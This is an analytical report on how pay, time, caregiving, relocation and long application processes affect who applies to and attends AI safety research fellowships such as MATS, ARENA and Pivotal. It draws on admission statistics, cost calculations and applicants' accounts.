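Pivotal acknowledges that its calculator treats every pound as equal. Taking a stipend instead of a salary may slightly reduce what someone saves that year, or it may leave them unable to pay the rent. Counting intangible benefits makes this problem worse because they can't cover living expenses during the fellowship. The £10,000 that the invented parent assigns to them may be a fair estimate of what the fellowship is worth over a career. In cash, though, the parent receives a stipend and benefits worth £7,500 in total and gives up or spends £15,000. They would need £7,500 in savings, or a partner's income, to accept an offer that the formula counts as a gain of £2,500.

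The formula also covers only the nine weeks of the fellowship. If the parent's employer grants leave, this makes little difference. If they have to resign, two weeks without work afterwards would cost them almost £2,700, more than their whole gain from the place. Pivotal ignores attitudes to risk because an applicant stakes only about three hours. This is reasonable for the decision to apply, but an applicant who expects to resign if accepted also faces a much larger risk. Pivotal says that some past fellows did quit their jobs and that this often worked well, but that it is unclear what they should have entered in the calculator.

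Ignoring extensions can also make a fellowship look worse than it is. Pivotal funds strong projects for up to six more months, and about 90% of fellows who sought an extension in one recent cohort got one. MATS accepts about 80% of those who apply for its 6- to 12-month extension, and it covers their housing and pays them a stipend. An extension can give a fellow time to find a job, but it is less useful to a parent who arranged only nine weeks of childcare or leave from work.

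Tax can raise or lower the result. Someone who enters their salary before tax overstates what they would lose. If the parent's £12,000 were £9,000 after tax and the stipend were untaxed, the gain from a place would rise to £5,500, the same as if the program had paid for the childcare and second home. But stipends may be taxed too, as MATS warns its fellows.

Many people also apply to several programs. Ten applications with a 3.5% chance each would give someone a 30% chance of at least one offer if the decisions were independent. The actual chance is lower, because programs look for similar strengths and someone rejected by one is more likely to be rejected by the others. A second offer is also worth much less than the first, since nobody can attend two full-time programs at once. Pivotal notes that this lowers the value of each application, although applying to all ten may still be sensible.

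### Objections to the calculator

A reader who had found the low odds demotivating commented that the case against applying was stronger than Pivotal allowed. The reader argued that many applicants are looking for a new position and already make as many applications as they have energy for, so applying to Pivotal takes the place of another application rather than free time. Pivotal replied that people could account for this when valuing their time, and that what they would otherwise do during the fellowship mattered far more, because the fellowship lasts over a hundred times as long as the application.

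The first part of the reply is correct, but it means that an hourly wage can be the wrong value to put on an applicant's time. Suppose the undergraduate could spend three hours on something else that gave them a 10% chance of a post that would leave them £5,000 better off. Those hours would be worth £167 each instead of £20, and the four-hour Pivotal application would turn from a gain of £180 into a loss of about £410. The comparison of hours also leaves out the odds. A nine-week fellowship at 40 hours a week is 360 hours, but an applicant with a 3.5% chance can expect fewer than 13 of them on average, in return for about three hours of applying. The fellowship therefore counts for about four times as many hours as the application, not a hundred times.

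The reader also suspected that a few exceptional people have good odds and most have almost none, which could well be true. If 100 strong candidates among 1,000 applicants took 30 of the 35 places, each would have a 30% chance and everyone else about 0.6%. The 3.5% average would apply to neither group. The invented parent should clearly apply if they belong to the strong group and clearly not otherwise. Pivotal advises people to compare themselves with past fellows, but says these have ranged from first-semester undergraduates to software engineers with decades of experience. A newcomer from another profession may find it hard to tell which group they are in.

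Pivotal was asked whether fellowships were becoming more competitive. It guessed that acceptance rates across the field had stayed roughly constant for two years because programs had grown along with interest. Its own places rose from 15 in 2024 to 38 in 2025. It thought the standard for the last person admitted had stayed about the same, even if the best applicants had become stronger. A stable average acceptance rate does not settle the reader's point, because chances could still vary widely between applicants.

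Pivotal agreed that applicants should subtract the intangible benefits of their current job or next-best option. A teacher who already finds their work meaningful would give up more than a salary. The reader also noted that people learn more from applications with better odds, because these lead to interviews, while most rejections come without feedback. Applications with better odds are also more likely to produce several offers at about the same time, which lets people compare them. Pivotal considered the difference in what applicants learn too small to matter much.

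Repeated rejection is also psychologically hard on applicants. Pivotal accepted this and suggested including it in the value applicants put on their time. An unemployed person who hates applying might use £200 an hour, while a well-paid person who enjoys it might use £5. At £200, the undergraduate in Pivotal's example would lose £540 by applying. The formula can account for the strain of rejection, but only if applicants know to enter a figure that may be very different from their pay. The reader was still unsure whether applying was worthwhile, but thought they might do so anyway.

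### Application costs as a screen

A burdensome application can have a purpose. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982), the economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser studied what they called ordeals, burdens such as queues and tedious forms that welfare programs impose on claimants. An ordeal can be worth the time it wastes if it discourages people with little need more than people in real need, because the program can then spend more on those in real need. For this to work, the burden must be smaller, relative to the benefit, for the people the program wants to reach than for others.

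A queue can help direct a welfare payment to poor people, because an hour of waiting usually costs a well-paid person more in lost earnings. The same mechanism can harm a research fellowship, where a high hourly wage is often a sign of experience. A long application form then discourages people with valuable skills and little spare time, while people with free evenings finish it.

Nanda describes the application task as a fairly realistic simulation of research, and tells people that they probably shouldn't apply if it does not sound fun. Someone who enjoys interpretability will find 12 hours of it less of a burden than someone who only likes the idea of the job, so the task meets Nichols and Zeckhauser's condition better than 12 hours of form-filling would. The task still screens for spare time, since applicants may study for as long as they like before the 12 hours begin, which favours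 those who can take weeks to prepare.

The time it takes to apply also limits the number of applicants. If halving Pivotal's three-hour form doubled the number of applicants, the acceptance rate would fall to 1.75%, and applicants would still spend a total of about 86 hours for each place. The shorter form would lower the hypothetical parent's break-even chance of acceptance to 2.8%, which would justify applying at the current acceptance rate but not at 1.75%. Experiments could test whether shorter forms attract that many more people, and economists have run such experiments in other fields.

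### Friction as a test of commitment

Some people in the field see the difficulty of applying and attending as a useful filter. In an online discussion about recruiting mid-career professionals, one commenter suggested that it might be good to ask people to quit a job and take a large pay cut for an uncertain three months, because this would select those who are really committed. The commenter then partly withdrew the suggestion, because family obligations prevent some people from attending however committed they are, but still thought such filters were underrated. The commenter also doubted that organisers could tell who was committed before a program began.

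Programs have some reason to look for applicants who are willing to give up something valuable, because they lose time and money when a fellow drops out or returns to their old career. That willingness is harder to fake than enthusiasm on a form. If two engineers have the same salary, savings and family situation and only one applies, that one probably wants the place more.

Friction can identify the more committed of two people in similar circumstances, but applicants' circumstances are rarely that similar, and it is a poor way to compare a student with a parent who has a mortgage. If the intangible value in Pivotal's formula is a rough measure of commitment, the invented parent is more committed than the undergraduate, at £10,000 against £8,000. Yet at average odds, the four-hour form deters only the parent. To have the same break-even chance as the undergraduate, the parent would have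 to value the intangible benefits at about £34,000, more than four times the undergraduate's figure.

There is little evidence on what long selection processes achieve, and most of it concerns skill. MATS (2026) analysed several cohorts and found that scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in, but had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. Information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort. These results probably understate how informative the tests are, because mentors rated only people who were admitted, and fellows with low test scores presumably got in on other strengths. Even so, the results weaken the case for asking thousands of people to take another test.

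The five-hour take-home test gave a similar result. The scores of the 87 people who completed it had almost no correlation with MATS's overall scores for them (0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a plausible range from −0.17 to 0.26). A correlation would be hard to detect in this group because it was small and everyone in it had already passed several rounds. The test may have measured something that MATS's score missed, or one of the two may have been mostly noise.

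Nanda defends the long task as a way to find talented people who don't look good on paper. In one cohort, five of eight fellows had little previous experience of interpretability, and Nanda reports that they did very well. A shorter application that relied on CVs might have missed them, creating a different barrier for people changing careers. The example shows that a long task can find skilled newcomers, but it doesn't show that the most committed newcomers are the ones who can spare the time for it.

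MATS's comparison of returning and first-time applicants is its closest measure of persistence. Returning applicants were more successful, mainly because they passed the early stages more often, and the gap was much smaller among people who reached the final stage. Returning applicants may have been more committed, but they may also have gained skills between attempts or learned how the process worked.

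A better test would compare fellows with similar skills who gave up different amounts to attend. If friction selects for commitment, those who left a job or moved a long way should finish the program and stay in the field more often than those who gave up little. But fellows with no job to return to would also have stronger financial reasons to stay, so the comparison would need to separate commitment from a lack of alternatives. It would still leave out equally committed people whom the friction kept away.

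## What admission records show

The most detailed public admission records come from MATS. A set of 31 analyses, dated 10 May 2026, covers five cohorts of MATS applicants, up to the tenth cohort in summer 2026. The analyses have no named author and are not on MATS's own website. Their count of 126 offers is consistent with the cohort of 120 fellows described in MATS's *Summer 2026*. Some of the written conclusions contradict the tables beside them, and in those cases it is safer to rely on the tables.

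### The MATS funnel for summer 2026

Summer 2026 was the first round in which MATS reviewed applications centrally instead of leaving each stream to review its own. Applicants first filled in a form about their background, experience and motivation, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell short. A language model then scored the rest against set criteria, and people with high enough scores went on to individual streams. Each stream ranked the applicants it wanted. MATS reports how many people were left at each point:

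| Stage | People | Share of all applicants | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | – |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached the stream stage | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Got a test, interview or ranking from a stream | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

The biggest cut came at the scoring stage, where 1,187 people left the process. For the empirical track, which about three-quarters of applicants chose, the score was:

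score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Relevance was 1 for experience that directly matched the streams an applicant was interested in, 0.85 for experience in a neighbouring area and 0.60 for experience in a distant one. Someone with equal marks in all three categories would therefore score 20% less if their experience was distant. Technical execution was a weighted average of machine learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). Software engineering, the main strength of many people who want to change careers, thus made up only about a tenth of the total.

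Favoring applicants with related experience selects for ability if that experience predicts good research. But it also suggests that many mid-career applicants have less than the average 5.7% chance of admission, which makes the time spent applying harder for them to justify. The weights may also not be ideal. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that marks for machine learning engineering did not help predict which applicants the streams ranked.

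The odds also varied by research track. About 6.4% of people who chose the empirical track received an offer from MATS, compared with 3.8% for policy and strategy and 2.2% (6 of 277) for compute infrastructure. People could choose several tracks, so these groups overlap. An experienced civil servant or data-centre engineer would probably have looked first at the tracks with the lowest odds.

The funnel does not separate people whom MATS rejected from people who withdrew. It also starts with people who completed the first form, so it leaves out anyone who gave up partway through it.

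Figures for summer 2025 allow a rough estimate of how many people leave after the first form. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, MATS co-executive director Ryan Kidd said that MATS had accepted 4–5% of people who filled in the first form for its last program, and 6.5–7% of those who also completed the applications to mentors. MATS's *Summer 2025* gives a cohort of 98 fellows, and the analyses count 1,454 completed applications for that round. If Kidd was describing the same round, about 1,960 to 2,450 people filled in the first form, and roughly 500 to 1,000 of them never completed an application to a mentor. MATS may have screened some of them out, but others probably ran out of time or lost interest.

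### Applying widely and applying again

People who applied to more streams were more likely to be ranked. MATS's *B9 — Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* reports that streams ranked 5.5% of people who applied to one or two streams and 18.7% of those who applied to three to five, though the two groups had similar average scores (1.29 and 1.37). The rate reached 29.5% for people who applied to 16–20 streams, but their scores were also much higher.

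The written conclusion is that applying to more streams has only a small effect once applicants' quality is taken into account. However, in the statistical model that included both the number of streams and the quality score, the number of streams had the larger coefficient (0.28 against 0.19, on a common scale), so extra applications probably help. The evidence is not conclusive, because people who apply to a single stream may differ in ways the score misses. The analysis also includes 1,059 people at this stage, while the funnel includes 804.

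The pattern is similar at SPAR, a remote program that matches participants with research mentors. SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports autumn 2025 acceptance rates of 13% for people who applied to one or two projects, 20% for three to five and 33% for six to ten. A carer who can take part from home may therefore still be at a disadvantage if they only have time to apply to one or two projects.

Returning applicants also did better than first-time applicants. About 26% of the summer 2026 pool had applied to MATS before. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that streams ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Among empirical applicants who reached the stream stage, returning applicants were still ahead, at 25.9% compared with 14.6%. Whatever the reason, people who have time to apply only once cannot benefit from this advantage.

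### Women in the applicant pool

The share of women among MATS applicants who stated their gender rose from 24% in cohort 7 to 31% in cohort 10. MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* also compares how often women and men passed selection, with 95% confidence intervals to show the uncertainty in each rate.

| Cohort | Women among those who stated a gender | Women who passed | Men who passed |
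|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 126 of 517 (24%) | 11.1% (6.7–17.8%) | 8.2% (5.9–11.4%) |
| 8 | 228 of 845 (27%) | 5.3% (3.0–9.0%) | 7.0% (5.2–9.4%) |
| 9 | 205 of 700 (29%) | 10.2% (6.8–15.2%) | 9.3% (7.0–12.2%) |
| 10 | 430 of 1,373 (31%) | 7.0% (4.9–9.8%) | 8.3% (6.7–10.2%) |

Across the four cohorts, 7.8% of women (77 of 989) and 8.2% of men (194 of 2,376) passed. Women passed slightly more often than men in two cohorts and slightly less often in the other two. Given these sample sizes, the true rates could differ by about two percentage points in either direction. For cohorts 7 and 8, the pass figures are approximations based on other records rather than counts of offers.

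If women make up less than a third of applicants and pass review at about the same rate as men, most of the gender gap probably arises before anyone applies. Making the review fairer would then do little to change who takes part, but changing a program's terms or advertising might do more.

The figures do not prove that the programs' terms deter women from applying, partly because nobody knows what share of the people able and willing to do the research are women. If that share is 31%, the same as among applicants, women are not staying away. Equal pass rates also do not rule out a biased review. If only the most determined and best-qualified women apply, they should pass more often than men, and an equal rate would mean that the review was biased against them.

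Gender is also unrecorded for about 38% of applicants in cohort 10, and for a higher proportion in the earlier cohorts. If only a fifth of those cohort 10 applicants were women, women would make up 27% of the cohort's applicants rather than 31%.

Even if a gap were proven, its cause would still be unknown. Women might be put off by a move to Berkeley or by the lack of childcare, or fewer of them might have studied machine learning or heard of the program. The analyses also cover race, but MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* warns that small groups and missing answers limit what those figures can show.

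### Education, age and career stage

The share of applicants with doctorates may not have fallen in cohort 10, because the education figures for that cohort appear incomplete. According to MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the recorded share rose from 20% in cohort 6 to 28% in cohort 9, then dropped to 8% in cohort 10. But the cohort 10 figures add up to only 75%, while those for every earlier cohort add up to between 98% and 101%. If most of the missing quarter had doctorates, there was no fall. A reworded question, or an answer that the analysis missed, could have caused the gap.

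Up to cohort 9, the pool moved towards people with more formal qualifications, as the share with only a bachelor's degree fell from 44% to 35% and the doctoral share grew. The written conclusion, however, is that the pool is moving towards people with fewer formal qualifications.

Education level is a poor guide to career stage because the bachelor's group could include both a new graduate and an engineer with 20 years of experience.

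Age would be more useful, but MATS has given ages only for fellows. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd said their median age was 27 and the oldest recent fellow was about 55 or 60. About 20% had not finished a bachelor's degree and 15% already had a PhD. MATS therefore admits some older people, but at least half of its fellows are too young to have worked for ten years after university. Without applicants' ages, it is impossible to tell whether older people rarely apply or are accepted less often when they do.

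ARENA publishes more about its participants' careers, though also only for people it admitted. It describes a large proportion of its January 2026 group as mid-career software engineers, but says the vast majority of participants were in their mid-twenties to early thirties, so few of them can have had ten years of experience. Seven of the 29 had worked as software engineers for at least a year. The next bootcamp, in May and June 2026, had 26 participants. Four had worked as software engineers for at least a year, 12 held or were working towards a doctorate, and eight already worked in AI safety or were on fellowships in the field.

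This change could reflect who applied, whom ARENA chose, or chance in a small group. After a similar shift towards doctorates in spring 2025, ARENA suggested that its selection process might be responsible, because it favoured people who had already engaged substantially with AI safety. Someone with a demanding job in another field has less time to build that record. ARENA also advertises mainly on the 80,000 Hours job board, AI safety forums and its own mailing list, so many experienced people may never hear of it.

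Women made up 6 of 27 participants at ARENA's sixth bootcamp, 10 of 29 at its seventh and 7 of 26 at its eighth. The combined figure is 28%, close to the share of women among MATS applicants.

The records contain even less information about location. About half of MATS fellows are international, but this figure does not show how many lived outside the United States when they applied. ARENA lists where its participants came from, but not how many came from each place. Its lists for the fifth, seventh and eighth bootcamps include Argentina, India, the Philippines and Turkey, but no African country. African applicants may have been rare, less successful or unable to accept an offer.

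### Places that people could not take up

ARENA's reports contain the clearest sign that circumstances keep capable people out. Five of the 33 people selected for its spring 2025 bootcamp could not attend, and neither could nine of the 34 selected for January 2026. For the following bootcamp, eight of the 35 selected could not attend, although a summary in the same report gives 30 offers, which would leave only three who did not come. Across the three bootcamps, about a fifth of those selected did not take part.

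All of these people had passed ARENA's selection process, so a lack of ability doesn't explain their absence. The figure also excludes everyone who knew from the start that they couldn't spend five weeks in London. ARENA attributes the absences at the two 2026 bootcamps to a mixture of personal circumstances. These could include an employer refusing leave, a sick parent or a better offer elsewhere, so not every case necessarily involves a structural barrier.

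Four participants in the January 2026 group had impressed ARENA in earlier rounds but had been unable to come in person until then. Letting people defer a place could therefore help those with a temporary obstacle, such as a work project or a new baby, but not those with a permanent one.

Longer notice may also help, but ARENA's figures do not show that it does. ARENA began giving about six weeks' notice after participants in an earlier bootcamp complained that a month was too short. The share who could not attend was 15% in the first round with the longer notice and 26% in January 2026, with about the same notice, a difference of only a few people.

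### What the coding test predicts

Applicants to MATS's seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts took the same timed coding test from CodeSignal. Asking people with little spare time to take the test is easier to justify if it helps MATS choose better researchers.

MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* first examined whether the CodeSignal test predicted admission. In a random pair of one successful and one unsuccessful applicant, the successful one had the higher score 70% to 78% of the time, depending on the cohort, compared with 50% if the test had no predictive value.

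MATS then compared admitted fellows' test scores with their mentors' later ratings of them. The correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, for groups of 57, 70 and 71 fellows. The combined correlation is about −0.09, with a plausible range from roughly −0.23 to 0.05. Fellows with better test scores did not receive noticeably better ratings.

The test could still be useful for the whole applicant pool, since mentors rated only admitted fellows. The separate ratings that make up the total also suggest that fellows with low scores got in on other strengths. In cohort 8, fellows with lower coding scores tended to get higher marks for knowledge of AI safety and for commitment to its aims (a correlation of −0.33 for both).

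The ratings are also imperfect. MATS found that mentors' ratings of different qualities mostly reflected a single overall impression, so a fellow who was pleasant to work with might score well on everything. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that no piece of information from the application, including the coding test, strongly predicted mentors' ratings in all three cohorts.

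In summer 2026, MATS made an exception to advance 14 applicants because of their coding test scores. According to MATS, streams ranked five of them but none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had advanced in the normal way. A coding test may help someone with an unusual CV even if it adds little for most applicants. Making the test optional could keep this benefit without taking up everyone else's time.

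The analyses recommend that MATS drop the test or give it less weight. For winter 2027, MATS still gave some empirical applicants a coding assessment.

### Figures that are missing

MATS's demographic analyses cover gender, race, education and whether applicants are students, but not age, country, years of work or caregiving responsibilities. ARENA reports some of these for participants but not for applicants. Figures on caregiving appear to be missing for both groups.

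Most of the gaps would be cheap to fill:

| Missing figure | What a program would have to record | What it would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished applications | How many people open each form or test, and where they stop | Which tasks make people give up |
| Withdrawals | Whether each person withdrew or was rejected, with a reason | How much of the funnel is due to applicants' own decisions |
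| Declined offers | The main reason, such as pay, leave, visa, family or another offer | Which terms cost the program people it wanted |
| Career stage | Age band and years of full-time work | Whether experienced people rarely apply or rarely get in |
| Location | Country of residence and need for a visa | Whether distance or visa rules deter people |
| Caregiving | Regular care for a child or adult | Whether carers apply, pass and accept at the same rates as others |
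| Finances | Approximate salary given up, and whether savings would cover the stay | Whether the stipend limits who can accept |
| Exceptions | Requests for remote or part-time places, and the decisions | Whether flexible terms are available in practice |

It is practical for a fellowship to publish figures on who applies. New America, a think tank that funds journalists, scholars and filmmakers, breaks down its applicants by location, profession, gender and age in *Who Applied?* (2025).

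Questions about children or savings are sensitive, and applicants may fear that their answers will count against them. A program could put these questions on a separate form that reviewers never see. The gaps in MATS's gender data suggest that many people would still leave them blank, so the program would also have to report how many people answered.

One program would need several rounds to learn much about a small group. If 100 of MATS's applicants were carers and they had the average chance of success, about six would receive offers. But nearly one time in five, three or fewer would receive offers by chance, so MATS could not reliably tell from a single cohort that carers had half the average chance. Programs could learn more quickly by asking applicants the same questions and combining their totals.

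Better records would still leave out people who never applied, but some programs could reach part of that group. MATS has invited people to sign up to be notified when applications open, and ARENA has a mailing list. Either could send a short survey to people who signed up but did not apply.

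## What applicants and career-changers report

People who have tried to enter AI safety from another career can explain decisions that appear only as numbers in admission records. The largest collection of their accounts, published online in 2026, comes from interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were seriously trying to join the field and seven leaders and recruiters from its organisations. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years, and some for more than 30, in areas such as technology, law, government and healthcare. Thirteen people in the study called the move the most complicated career change they had ever made.

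The interviewers recruited most of the professionals through their earlier article, which had invited readers to describe successful and unsuccessful attempts to enter the field. That article drew on seven interviews and one written response from organisations, mostly ones working on governance or on recruiting and training people. The interviewers acknowledged that they had initially assumed the routes into non-research jobs were narrow. In both rounds, they sorted responses into themes and compared them across interviews.

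### Time, money and in-person tests

Most of the professionals had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses, conferences and mentoring. Someone with ten spare hours a week would need about seven months to put in 300 hours, and a parent with four would need almost a year and a half.

At least three people had left stable, well-paid jobs while responsible for a family. For seven, continuing no longer felt sustainable. Five had turned to building their own projects, and three more were considering it.

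One interviewee raised the problem of multi-day, in-person work tests. Applicants who live near the office need only a few days' leave, but those far from the hubs also have to travel, and may need a visa, before they know whether they will get the job. Another interviewee went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests that took eight hours in total and a separate work trial. Five interviewees said that applications often take much longer than organisations estimate.

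Employers described the same process differently. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single post, and a hiring manager elsewhere routinely found at least 20 people per round who seemed ready to advance. With so many applicants, an organisation has to reject many capable people however it selects. Another organisation found that some candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials. The interviewers had no independent measure of the professionals' skills, so they could not tell who had met a structural barrier and who had lost to stronger candidates.

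### What carries over to research programs

Much of this testimony concerns jobs, many of them in operations, communications or management. The interviewers observed in their first article that aspiring researchers have a clearer route, from a course to a fellowship to a job, even if each step is hard. The table gives a rough judgement of how far the main complaints apply to research programs.

| Complaint | Who raised it | Relevance to research programs |
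|---|---|---|
| Forms take longer than advertised | Five interviewees | High, since fellowship applicants report the same |
| Little useful feedback after rejection | Seven interviewees | High, since people often apply to fellowships more than once |
| Tests require several days in person | One interviewee | Low for selection, which is mostly remote, but the programs themselves require a much longer absence |
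| Selection lasts many months | One interviewee | Low, since MATS sends offers about two months after its deadline |
| Screening rewards familiarity with the community | Five interviewees on the hiring side | Moderate, since ARENA has suggested that its own selection may favour people already engaged with AI safety |
| Unpaid entry work favours people with savings | Three interviewees who knew people unable to afford it | Moderate, since most fellowships pay but preparing for them usually does not |
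| Outsiders cannot interpret job titles | Four interviewees | Low |

In one account of applying for research fellowships, a person living in South Africa applied to seven programs, received several rejections and got into MATS in mid-November. They resigned the following Monday and had six weeks to leave their flat. They had planned to secure a fellowship before leaving their job, which removed much of the risk.

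This applicant complained mainly about deadlines. Several programs set their second-round deadlines on the same weekend, and a week was enough for one application but not for several. Choosing mentors also took time. Someone who spends 20 minutes reading about each of ten mentors needs more than three hours before answering any questions. The applicant asked programs to allow two weekends for the second round so that people with full-time jobs could compete with students.

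Technical problems made the tests harder too. The proctoring software for one three-hour test did not work over the applicant's home internet connection, so they had to use mobile data. During another test, it ended the session without explanation, and the applicant could submit their work only because they had recorded their own screen.

A survey of 37 people in Australia and New Zealand gives some idea of which barriers matter to people far from the hubs. Seventeen already worked in AI safety and 20 hoped to. Respondents rated how much each of 15 barriers had affected them, on a scale up to 5. The table shows average ratings for the barriers most relevant to in-person programs.

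| Barrier | All 37 | Governance (13 people) | Technical work (21 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few well-paid local jobs | 3.11 | 3.46 | 2.81 |
| Lack of mentorship | 3.03 | 2.62 | 3.30 |
| Too few good local training programs | 2.49 | 2.77 | 2.33 |
| Weak local networks | 2.33 | 2.54 | 2.15 |
| Financial limits | 2.24 | 2.92 | 1.90 |

People in technical work rated the lack of mentorship highest, and a fellowship in Berkeley or London would provide a mentor. But it would not address the shortage of jobs in Australia, so someone who wanted to stay there might gain less from attending than someone willing to emigrate. Financial limits seemed to matter more to people in governance, but the groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance.

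### Whether the barriers interlock

An editor who spent 15 years in Russian-language media and now lives in the United States argued in a 2026 essay that programs addressing a single barrier to entering AI safety often miss people who face several at once. A mid-career person from outside the English-speaking world may have little money to spare, foreign qualifications, few contacts, no time to build a portfolio and no familiarity with the field's customs. According to the editor, removing one of these barriers is not enough because the others still keep the person out.

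The editor also distinguishes barriers that people can overcome themselves from those they can't. Someone with an unfamiliar CV can publish a small project that shows what they can do. Contacts are harder to make from a distance, since a conference livestream includes the talks but not the conversations in the corridor. Financial limits are also largely outside a person's control. The editor says that someone who can study and volunteer for six months without an income is subsidized by savings, family or a partner.

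Language can affect how reviewers judge an application. People in AI safety tend to state their assumptions and how confident they are in each claim. The editor argues that a writer from a tradition where authority comes from synthesis may look to them like a poor reasoner when only the style differs. MATS forbids applicants to use language models to write any part of an application unless a form or test allows it, and may disqualify those who break this rule. Recruiters in the interviews described AI-written applications as a growing problem, which gives MATS a reason for the rule, but it also prevents second-language writers from using these tools to make their English more fluent.

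If barriers interlock, removing two together should bring in more applicants than the combined effect of removing each alone, which programs could test. Suppose 100 capable people don't apply to a program, 30 only because they cannot relocate, 50 only because they cannot live on the stipend, and 20 for both reasons. Allowing remote work would let 30 of them apply and raising the stipend would let 50 apply, but doing both would let all 100 apply, 20 more than the two separate effects combined. If all 100 faced both problems, neither change alone would let anyone apply.

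A former AI research scientist in Canada wrote that having a family meant they could not "just move to the Bay Area/London". They had also failed technical interviews at AI safety organisations, left an earlier job partly because of their mental health, and had a grant application rejected without feedback. A remote fellowship would have removed the need to move but not solved the other problems. The failed interviews may also reflect selection on ability, so even removing every structural barrier might not have been enough. An adviser from Successif, which helps mid-career and senior professionals move into work with more social impact, invited them to apply for its support.

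A product manager in London, a hub for AI safety research, did not need to relocate but had two young daughters and needed a minimum income. The manager therefore ruled out short-term and grant-funded work, which would seem to exclude most fellowships.

In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026), a freelance web designer, describes treating paid work as a side project for six months. Marais redesigned a website for one AI safety organisation and a page for another, both unpaid, and by June had promising leads but no confirmed contract. As a freelancer, Marais could rearrange working hours more easily than most employees, but still needed an income and wanted opportunities that did not require moving away for months.

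In *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* (2025), by contrast, a late-career urban planning consultant listed a job with a reduced workload, a supportive family, and money for courses and travel. None of the usual barriers applied, and according to an update to the piece, the consultant became operations director at MATS that June. Distance did not prevent the applicant in South Africa from moving either, since the applicant mentioned no dependants and MATS provides housing, travel and a stipend.

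These cases are consistent with interlocking barriers, but most also fit a simpler explanation: each barrier adds to the burden of applying, and people give up when the total is too high, so removing any one barrier can be enough. For the hypothetical parent in the calculations based on Pivotal's formula, either a childcare payment or a shorter form made applying worthwhile. "Interlocking" better describes barriers that no other benefit can make up for. For example, a higher stipend does not give someone a visa, and a person who gets a visa may still have no care for a disabled relative.

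Some barriers also cause others, so the editor's conclusion is too pessimistic in places. A person with more money can work fewer paid hours, spend the time building a portfolio, and travel to events where they meet people. A grant could therefore lower three barriers at once.

The argument still matters for judging trials of new program designs. If an unpaid remote program attracted few mid-career people, its organisers might conclude that relocation had not been much of a barrier, even though relocation and pay had both kept people away.

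### The mid-career case against fellowships

Some people in the field think fellowships are the wrong format for established professionals. One writer argued in 2026 that it is unreasonable to ask such people to quit a job and take a large pay cut for a three-month program with no guarantee of stable work afterwards. The writer said that fellowships suit people at the start of a career, and that the field should instead approach experienced people directly and help fund their transition. Others replied that the sacrifice helps select for commitment.

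Unemployment after a program can cost more than the pay cut during it. An engineer who earns $150,000 a year and resigns to join MATS for 12 weeks would give up about $34,600 in salary and receive $19,200, a loss of $15,400 before accounting for tax and free housing. Four months of job hunting afterwards would cost another $50,000 in lost salary. Even a 30% chance of that would roughly double the expected loss.

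MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, which suggests that the risk is moderate for its fellows as a whole. But half of those fellows are 27 or younger, and a 45-year-old may find it harder to get a job at a suitable level. Alumni of career-transition programs told the interviewers that meaningful numbers of people in their cohorts, including some with deep experience in technology or finance, had concluded that the field was closed to them and gone elsewhere. These reports are second-hand, and the programs may not have been research fellowships.

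The critic also thinks that a week of reading and a weekend workshop could teach an experienced professional enough about AI safety to start contributing. Several people from organisations similarly told the interviewers that a senior professional could learn the context for most non-research jobs in weeks. A reader who had run an AI safety organisation in Australia and New Zealand doubted this, because understanding how people in the field disagree takes much longer than learning a summary of their positions. The critic may be right about managers and communications staff, but not about all research. A lawyer may need little new training for AI policy research, but would have to learn to program and run experiments for technical research, so a weekend workshop could at best help them decide whether to start.

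In *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026), a participant in the Generator Residency, a program at Constellation for people in non-research roles, argues that any transition program needs to lead to a job that uses a person's existing skills. Mid-career people also compare the field with well-run employers they already know. Several residents were surprised by unclear expectations and poor communication from senior colleagues. An experienced professional who saw the same problems might decide against moving permanently into the field, even if they could afford the fellowship.

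### Caregiving

Almost no carers have published accounts of applying to, attending or declining an in-person AI safety research program. The closest accounts come from parents changing careers. The product manager in London took about 18 months to find a role, and said that ten applications had led to no interviews. The manager took an online course in the evenings while working full time and raising two children, and relied on a supportive wife. In January 2025 the manager joined MATS as a research manager, a permanent job that gave the family the stability it needed, which a fellowship probably would not have.

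A neuroscientist who left academia for full-time AI safety research had worried about supporting a family, but later wished they had moved sooner. One person who responded to Marais said a mentor was leaving the field because of family obligations and the need to earn more. These cases do not show how often parents enter AI safety or how often family obligations drive people out, and neither concerns someone who cares for a disabled or elderly adult.

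Parents' accounts of attending conferences help explain what a longer program would involve. *Some hardworking dads in EA* (Wise, 2025) describes families in the effective altruism movement where fathers look after the children so that mothers can work or travel. Two women brought babies to a meeting in New Zealand, and their partners stood at the back of the lecture theatre, ready to take the babies outside. A woman at the charity evaluator GiveWell commented that her stay-at-home husband had brought their children on her work trips for more than two years.

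All of these arrangements depend on a partner with time to spare, and they are much easier for a weekend than for a research program. The winter 2027 MATS program runs from 19 January to 10 April, so a parent who left their family at home would be away for up to 81 nights. If the family came too, the partner might have to take leave from work, and an older child would need a school place for one term. A single parent would have to pay for care or find a relative to help. Someone who looks after an adult with complex needs might have no substitute, because doctors, benefits and paid carers are often tied to one area.

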